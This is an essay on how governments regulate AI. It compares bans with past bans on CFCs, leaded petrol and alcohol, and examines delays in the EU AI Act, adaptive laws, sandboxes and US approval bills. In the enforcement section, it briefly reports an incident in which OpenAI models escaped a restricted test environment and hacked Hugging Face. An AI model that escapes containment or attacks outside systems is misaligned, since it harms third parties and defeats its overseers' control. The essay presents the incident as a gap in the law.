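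DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, could sell the replacements too, so it had less reason to fight the phase-out. Customers didn't mind either, because they wanted cold food and didn't care which gas was used. But many of the replacements are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

Some producers broke the ban on CFC-11. Montzka and colleagues (2018) found from air samples that emissions of the gas had risen by about a quarter after 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions had fallen sharply again by 2019. Air monitoring could not prevent this production, but it helped governments locate it.

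**Leaded petrol.** Refiners added a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking. In the United States, demand for leaded petrol had already begun to fall in 1975, when carmakers started fitting catalytic converters, which lead ruins. The government cut the permitted amount of lead in stages, to a tenth of a gram per gallon by 1986. Pirkle and colleagues (1994) measured the fall in Americans' blood lead from surveys that ended in 1991, five years before the formal ban. Strict limits therefore achieved nearly all of the measured fall, with some help from the removal of lead solder from food cans. Innospec, the last company making the additive for cars, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribery that had helped it keep selling the additive in Iraq.

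**Alcohol.** Prohibition outlawed making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. Illegal sellers kept no public accounts, so Miron and Zwiebel (1991) estimated consumption from drunkenness arrests, deaths from alcoholism and cirrhosis, and admissions to mental hospitals. Their estimates put *s* at about 0.3 at the start of Prohibition and 0.6 or 0.7 later. A ban might well be better than moderate regulation if *s* is 0.3, but worse if it is 0.6 or 0.7.

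Prohibition's health gains are uncertain. Deaths from cirrhosis were much lower in the 1920s than before the First World War, but much of the fall came before 1920, when many states had their own bans and wartime rules restricted brewing. Dills and Miron (2004) estimate that Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by only 10–20%. Illegal drink could also be more dangerous than legal drink. In 1930, adulterated Jamaica ginger, a medicinal extract that people drank for its alcohol, partly paralysed tens of thousands of Americans.

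So bans can succeed. But the two clear successes grew out of years of increasingly strict rules, and supporters of mitigation can claim much of the credit for them.

### When a ban works

A ban seems to work best when a few identifiable companies make the product, users can get what they want another way, and secret production is difficult or leaves traces. It also needs to cover the places people could import the product from. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty and paid poorer countries to switch, and every country eventually joined.

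Three cases cannot show which condition matters most, because the conditions tend to occur together. CFCs and leaded petrol had few producers and a good substitute, while alcohol had neither. None of these cases shows how a ban would work on a product with few producers and no good substitute, which roughly describes the most advanced AI.

Only a few companies can train frontier models, the most capable ones, and training them requires expensive chips and data centres that are hard to hide. This makes the companies easier to find than bootleggers. When a company runs its model on its own servers, a government with power over the company can also end access quickly. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy within days of the regulator's order.

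The other conditions are less favourable. Many tasks have substitutes, such as hiring an illustrator or using a search engine, but these often cost more or take longer. Someone attached to a companion chatbot may want the chatbot itself, much as a drinker wanted alcohol. DeepSeek's experience in Italy suggests that people could still use foreign services under a national ban unless the government also blocked websites, which would restrict far more than AI. A ban on frontier models could work well if the main producing countries agreed to it. One country acting alone could stop its own companies from building them, but would have more trouble keeping its residents from using them.

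An open-weight model already on people's computers is harder to suppress than home-made gin. A distiller needs fresh sugar for every batch and makes a smell that the neighbours may notice, whereas a model file can be copied almost for free, does not run out and leaves nothing in the air to detect. Training the model took a large company, but anyone who has a copy can keep using it without that company.

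CFCs had a similar problem, because ending production did not remove the gas already in refrigerators and insulation. The treaty could still succeed because that stock shrinks as old equipment leaks or is scrapped. Downloaded models do not disappear in the same way. They do become outdated, which matters for a chatbot that people compare with newer ones, but an old image model will make a fake nude from a photograph as convincingly in ten years as it does today.

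A ban could still stop companies from releasing new open-weight models and make websites remove the old ones. That would keep many new users from getting the models, but it would do little to stop people who already have the files from sharing them.

### What an imperfect ban would still remove

Supporters of a ban can reply that they don't need to catch every user. Companies cannot advertise an illegal product on television or raise money for it from pension funds, and a cautious employer will not build its business on it. Alcohol prohibition in the United States partly supports this argument. Americans drank about a third less even in its later years than before it, by Miron and Zwiebel's estimate, and consumption took roughly a decade after repeal to return to its old level.

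The Italian block hints at how this would work with software. In their later paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so people may have evaded the block mainly at home. A longer ban would probably reduce office use most, because employers can be fined and have IT departments to enforce the rules.

Whether this helps depends on the harm. Illustrators lose commissions because thousands of ordinary companies buy AI pictures, and those companies would mostly obey a ban. Energy use would also fall if fewer people sent requests, at least in countries that joined the ban. These are among the harms that narrower rules handle worst, so they are a better argument for a ban than the harms that usually make headlines. Sexual deepfakes are a poor argument because, although a ban might deter impulsive teenagers, committed users already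 have the models, and they kept posting on the forums described earlier after a major site closed.

A ban that is easy to evade first stops the people most likely to obey the law, and much of their AI use does little harm. An office that stops buying AI illustrations also stops using AI to translate letters and fix spreadsheets. Someone who thinks artists' lost commissions and AI's electricity use outweigh these benefits can reasonably accept the loss, but anyone worried mainly about fake nudes would be giving up the harmless uses for a small reduction in the harmful one.

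## Does regulation arrive too late?

Governments spent years tightening their rules on CFCs and leaded petrol before banning the substances. AI companies replace their models within months, so critics doubt that the same gradual method can control AI. One classic form of this doubt is Collingridge's dilemma, in which lawmakers know too little about a technology's harms while it is still easy to control, and have lost much of that control by the time they know more. Another is Marchant's pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the law.

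### Two versions of the objection

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a dilemma in a 1980 book. Early on, a government can easily change the course of a technology, but it doesn't know enough about the harm to justify doing so. Later it does know enough, but companies have invested in the technology and customers depend on it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his warning that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

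Chatbots fit this description fairly well. In 2021, legislators had almost no evidence about teenagers who confide in chatbots. By late 2025 they had lawsuits and experiments to learn from, but about 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an American law review article, explains why regulating at this later stage is difficult. The benefits of an innovation tend to come quickly and go to identifiable people and companies, who will defend it, while the harms tend to come later and fall on the public.

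Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University who studies the pacing problem, defines it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". New problems then fall under outdated rules or no rules at all. A society can respond by slowing the technology or speeding up the law.

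The two problems can occur separately. Parliaments that could legislate overnight would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because they wouldn't know what to forbid. Passing and enforcing a law takes time even when everyone fully understands the harm, so better knowledge would not remove the pacing problem.

Both problems threaten harm mitigation more than liability. A safety rule must describe in advance what companies have to do, so it can be missing or out of date when the harm occurs. In a negligence case, a court decides whether a company took reasonable care, and it can apply that test to a product launched yesterday. Judge-made law therefore avoids part of the pacing problem. Dickinson and Frazier go further and argue that it avoids the problem, but a judgment may come years after the injury, and until then other companies can only guess what the court will consider reasonable.

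People use the same objection to argue for opposite policies. Some, worried about entrenchment, may want to ban or pause AI while that is still possible, but others, worried about ignorance, may want no new rules yet. Dickinson and Frazier take the second view and write that "time is not of the essence". Their example is a California flammability rule for furniture, which in effect became a national standard and spread the use of flame-retardant chemicals whose health harms became clear only later.

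Lawmakers choosing between these policies need to ask which mistake would be harder to undo. A legislature can repeal a premature labelling rule, even if companies that sell labelling software object, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

A slow legislature would also be slow to pass a ban. Suppose, in the earlier model, that both regulation and a ban take five years to arrive. The country has no special rule during those years in either case, so the delay doesn't change the comparison, and regulation still does better until the harm passes 250. Delay favours a ban only if the ban can arrive sooner, which it sometimes can because its drafters don't have to define an adequate safeguard. But a late ban faces more resistance than a late safety rule, because it takes away a tool people have come to rely on.

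### How long the rules have taken

The table shows the number of months from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The EU dates come from the European Parliament's timetable *AI Act*, which its research service updated in October 2026.

| Rule | Date | Months after ChatGPT's release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's interim measures on generative AI apply | 15 August 2023 | 8½ |
| The AI Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 20 |
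| The Act's first prohibitions apply | 2 February 2025 | 26 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 32 |
| Marking duties apply to new systems, and fines to general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 44 |
| Marking duties apply to older systems, and the nudification ban starts | 2 December 2026 | 48 |
| Main high-risk duties apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | 2 December 2027 | 60 |
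| High-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 68 |

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, which gave the EU a head start, but the proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Parliament and the member states' governments added one during the negotiations.

The 60-month figure has little to do with generative AI because it covers the high-risk duties, which mainly concern uses such as credit scoring and hiring. Companies had automated those long before ChatGPT, so the true delay for them is even longer. The rules that matter most for chatbots and image generators took between 32 and 48 months.

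### Why the EU postponed its main duties

The main high-risk duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Act states them in general terms, for example by requiring human oversight, and leaves the details to technical standards. Once the EU has officially published a standard, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the matching duty. Without standards, each company has to work out for itself what the law requires.

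In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had produced one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

The Commission therefore proposed a delay in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission wanted the duties to start six or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards were ready. This was a form of sunrise clause, one of the devices that Dickinson and Frazier recommend. The Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards bodies are late again, the EU will face the same problem in 2027.

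The Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. In *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release about the vote, its two lead negotiators gave different reasons for the delay. Michael McNamara, a liberal, said the aim was legal certainty. Arba Kokalari, a conservative, said that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and cutting red tape. The EU published the law on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline, so companies that had prepared on time had already paid for much of the work.

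Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU postponed the duties without correcting this. Supporters of stricter rules can also object to the delay, because it lets more products escape the duties. A company that has lawfully sold a high-risk system before the start date can go on selling the same type without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A hiring program that first goes on sale in November 2027 could remain exempt for years. The Act's exemption for products already on the market adds to the entrenchment that Collingridge described.

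### Two faster responses

China published rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-made content, on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules required providers to label such content. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, says that ChatGPT quickly made both the rules and the term "deep synthesis" obsolete. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, then issued interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023.

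Neuillé treats this as a failure of early regulation, but it is also evidence that a regulator can correct an early rule quickly. The duty to label outlasted the term, and China extended that duty in 2025. The EU could hardly move as fast as China, because its laws need the agreement of an elected parliament and the member states' governments. That process also gives critics more chances to object before a rule takes effect.

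The EU moved much faster than usual after the Grok scandal. About 11 months passed between the first outcry in late December 2025 and the start of the nudification ban:

1. In March 2026, the governments and the Parliament each added a ban to their negotiating positions.
2. In May, their negotiators agreed on a text. Greens/EFA's *AI trilogue* (2026) says that the final talks slipped by a week because the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, tried to win an exemption for German industry.
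3. The governments gave their final approval on 29 June, and the presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed the law on 8 July, according to Radel-Cormann (2026), in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*.
4. Companies then had until 2 December to comply.

More than half of the 11 months therefore passed after the negotiators had agreed. The ban also moved quickly because the omnibus was already under negotiation, so nobody had to start a new law.

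Eleven months is still a long time for this kind of harm. According to Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM*, Grok generated around 23,000 sexual abuse images of children in 11 days. X restricted the feature within weeks, under public pressure, so the company's own decision protected most potential victims in the meantime.

### Drafting, application and enforcement

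A law can be late because legislators have not passed it, because it does not yet apply, or because nobody is ready to enforce it. The United States has mostly had the first kind of delay. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by mid-September. One would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits, as some states already do.

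The high-risk duties are the EU's main example of delayed application, but enforcement has been late too. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor when the Act's rules on chatbots and deepfakes started to apply in August 2026. Danes who came across an unlabelled deepfake therefore had no national authority to complain to.

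A week before the nudification ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Austria, Belgium and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that the Belgian parliament still had to pass a law appointing the authorities and had not set a date for the vote. Belgium's digital minister, Vanessa Matz, had supported the ban in talks with other governments and wanted the telecommunications regulator to play the central role in enforcing it. She said the work took longer because Belgium was dividing enforcement among several bodies.

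Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models before release, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The New York Times found in September that AI had made the gap between policy and technology one of the widest ever. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the newspaper's account of a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face. The EU AI Act generally exempts tests before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the European Commission could punish the breach. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's party,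 said the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such rapid change.

The three kinds of delay need different remedies. A country can shorten a delay in enforcement by appointing an authority and hiring staff before the law applies. Shortening a delay in application may require writing standards faster. Only a delay in drafting calls for a different way of writing laws.

### Which harms the law can catch up with

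*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that experience refutes the bleakest version of Collingridge's dilemma. Industrial democracies managed to clean up cars even after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. Advocates of control often lost the first political fights, but as the number of cars grew and engineers improved the technology, it became easier to show that controls were necessary and affordable. The article adds that late regulation can work only if the damage does not become irreversible before the law catches up.

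According to the article, societies have managed some risks well, including those from new technologies that cause familiar kinds of harm, such as pollution, and those from systems like civil aviation, where a limited number of competent organisations build caution into equipment and training. Societies have had more trouble with newly discovered kinds of harm, risks that depend heavily on how people behave, and technologies whose capabilities are broad and hard to define.

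By this standard, the energy and water that data centres use should be among the easier harms of AI to control, because a regulator can meter them whatever the model does. Emotional dependence is harder, since it depends on the user's behaviour as well as the chatbot's design. General-purpose models almost match the article's description of broad and poorly defined capabilities. Sexual deepfakes are a mixed case because regulators understand the harm well, but a victim can't undo the spread of a picture, so a law that arrived five years late would come too late to protect the people in the early pictures.

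### Rules that name the harm instead of the technology

Lawmakers can try to keep rules from becoming outdated by writing technology-neutral duties, which specify a result but not the means of achieving it. The Take It Down Act partly does this by covering both real and AI-made intimate images. Existing general laws can also apply to a new technology from the day it is released. Italy's privacy authority acted against ChatGPT four months after its release because the GDPR already covered any processing of personal data.

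Neutral duties also suit a product whose use changes. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that someone adapts to give mental health advice. The software may be almost the same, but the risk is much greater. A duty to protect people in a mental health crisis would cover the new use, while a rule that classified the chatbot by its original purpose might miss it.

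But drafters can build in assumptions without noticing. The U.S. Copyright Act of 1976 protects works fixed in any medium "now known or later developed". Its drafters expected new media, but that phrase doesn't settle who, if anyone, is the author of a machine-made picture. Dickinson and Frazier cite the legal scholar Brad Greenberg, who warned in 2016 that neutral wording in copyright law had often proved too general to fit new technologies.

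General wording can also shift the delay to a later stage instead of removing it. Legislators left open what counts as an adequate safeguard against nudification, and the European Commission is still working out the answer. Neutral duties work best when the harm is easy to recognise, as with a sexual image of a real person, and less well when people disagree about what the harm is.

### Laws with a date for review

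A legislature can also accept that it will make mistakes and plan to correct them. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper published by George Washington University, recommends this as the default approach to a new technology. It draws on the work of Jonathan Wiener, a scholar of risk regulation, and treats regulation as a kind of technology with its own benefits and risks. An adaptive law sets a first rule, provides for collecting evidence about how it works, and sets dates when officials must reconsider it.

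Computing thresholds show why the dates matter. Suppose a law is meant to cover models that cost more than $100 million to train, but sets the threshold as a number of computing operations. If the cost of computing halves every year, a model at the threshold costs about $3 million after five years, and the law covers many small companies that its drafters meant to exempt. If officials must reset the number every two years, the cost at the threshold never falls below $25 million. These figures are illustrative, but scheduled resets would work for any limit that drifts in a predictable direction.

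Review is harder when officials have to judge whether a rule prevents harm. The legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier point to the environmental impact statements that American law has required for decades. A statement may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, but government auditors found little information about the costs and benefits of the process. Dickinson and Frazier therefore want the law to specify who carries out a review, what they measure and which findings lead to a change.

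Scheduled reviews also give lobbyists a predictable opportunity to influence the law. The omnibus tightened the AI Act on nudification and loosened it on high-risk systems, and a future review could do either. An adaptive law therefore needs to specify what happens to a rule if legislators can't agree. A sunset clause lets the rule expire, which favours companies that dislike it, while keeping the rule in force until legislators agree favours the people it protects.

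*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* notes that learning from experience doesn't suit extreme risks, because the first bad experience may be a catastrophe. It suggests that officials work through possible scenarios for those risks in advance. It also predicts that people will evade rules, and recommends preparing to cope with the harm as well as trying to prevent it. For sexual deepfakes, that could mean helping victims find and remove pictures, since some users will keep their downloaded models whatever the law requires.

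### Testing under supervision

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under official supervision before selling it widely. The regulator sees how the product works, and the company learns what the law requires. Currie and colleagues recommend sandboxes because many regulators lack the expertise to examine AI models, and developers know far more than they disclose.

The EU requires each member state to have at least one sandbox, a remedy for slow regulation, but the omnibus postponed the deadline to August 2027. The governments had asked to postpone it further, to December 2027.

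Sandboxes suit lawful companies with a specific product, such as a startup selling software that marks exams. They are much less useful against harms that emerge slowly or at scale. Emotional dependence may take months to appear, and skill loss may take years. The operator of a nudification site will not volunteer for supervision. A company that has spent months working with officials may also expect lenient treatment afterwards, so a regulator should keep its enforcement staff separate from those running the sandbox.

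### Approval before release

Under the remedies above, a product is usually on sale while officials work out what to do. If a law requires approval first, the company has to wait for their decision before selling it. People are then not exposed to harm from the product while a slow regulator deliberates, and the company has a reason to hand over information quickly.

Three bills before the U.S. Congress would do some or all of this. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stricter state laws. The table compares them with the outline that Anthropic's chief executive published on 30 November.

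| Proposal | Before release | Who tests the model | Control of pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | The government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | Independent organisations | No direct limit |
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval | Independent organisations | No direct limit |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The model must meet government standards, and the government can block it | Government evaluators inside the company | The regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow |
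| Outline by Anthropic's chief executive | The government can block training or release | Outside evaluators inside the company | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to develop the next |

The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, comes closest to requiring a licence. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, covers more stages, because its evaluators would test a model even before the company used it internally. It would also hold developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

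Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but object to its timetable. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the law passed, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. Even if Congress had passed the draft in the week it appeared, those measures would not start until June 2028, about 66 months after ChatGPT's release. A new regulator does need time to hire evaluators, and Dickinson and Frazier would dismiss an earlier start as theatre. Congress could shorten the wait by funding the staff before the duties begin.

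Amodei's waiting period instead slows the technology to give testing and law more time to catch up. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version for itself and delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. A 14-day wait sets a company back far less than a 90-day wait would, and because it is voluntary, the company can drop it if a rival pulls ahead.

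Suppose a company produces a new model every six months, and a legally required 90-day wait lengthens each cycle to nine months. In the 48 months that the EU took to reach its last marking deadline, the company would produce about five models instead of eight. Lawmakers would have less to keep up with, but they would still be several models behind. The effect could be smaller, because the company could do other useful work during the wait.

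In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomes Amodei's plan but thinks it is far too weak. Lifland believes that making advanced AI safe will require many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

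Approval has other weaknesses as a way to address the harms people experience now. An official can test only for harms that somebody has thought of. A test before release could establish whether an image generator will undress a person in a photograph, but emotional dependence is harder to test for, and the four-week experiment with ChatGPT gave only mixed results. The American proposals, like the nonprofits' lawsuit against new models, would not cover nudification apps built on older models. The proposals could also delay safer chatbots.

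Approval is therefore easiest to justify for systems whose failure could be catastrophic, and for narrow products with a known danger, such as companion chatbots for children. Requiring approval for every chatbot and image generator would create a long queue, and large companies could withstand the wait more easily than small ones.

### Is the delay a choice?

Some critics reject the idea that law lags behind technology, because it makes the gap seem unavoidable. Karpf writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and points out that regulation affects which uses of a technology make money. On this view, companies can move quickly partly because lawmakers choose to let them. Amodei similarly argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of those who build and govern it, but he and Karpf disagree about who should make those choices.

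Genus and Stirling find a similar gap among scholars who use Collingridge's work. These scholars often cite his dilemma but pay less attention to power, including who decides which technologies receive investment and who benefits when control becomes expensive. Collingridge wanted people usually excluded from such decisions to have more influence over them. He also proposed ways to prevent entrenchment, such as keeping alternatives available and preferring many small units to a few large ones that depend on costly infrastructure. For example, if evidence shows that a chatbot does harm, a school that has kept its textbooks and written exams can stop using it much more easily than one that has rebuilt its courses around one company's product.

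The history of the omnibus is good evidence for these critics. The Commission and the governments wanted to give providers of older systems six extra months to mark AI-made content, the Parliament wanted three, and they settled on four. Neither that number nor the week's delay over German industry had a technical cause. According to the New York Times article that Uuk summarises, the Commission's leaders have yet to decide whether to strengthen AI regulation, because they fear it would hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries don't follow.

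Uncertainty can have political causes too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a theory of fisheries by the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters. When nobody knows how many fish a fishery can lose, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate, because someone profits from a larger catch. AI companies likewise gain if lawmakers treat missing evidence of harm as a reason to wait.

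But some of the delay was unavoidable. The Commission could not have predicted in 2021 how teenagers would use chatbots in 2025, even with a larger budget, and a testable standard for human oversight is difficult to write, even for people who want to finish it. The critics are most convincing about enforcement, because a government that votes for a ban knows months in advance that it will need an authority to enforce it, whatever AI companies release in the meantime.
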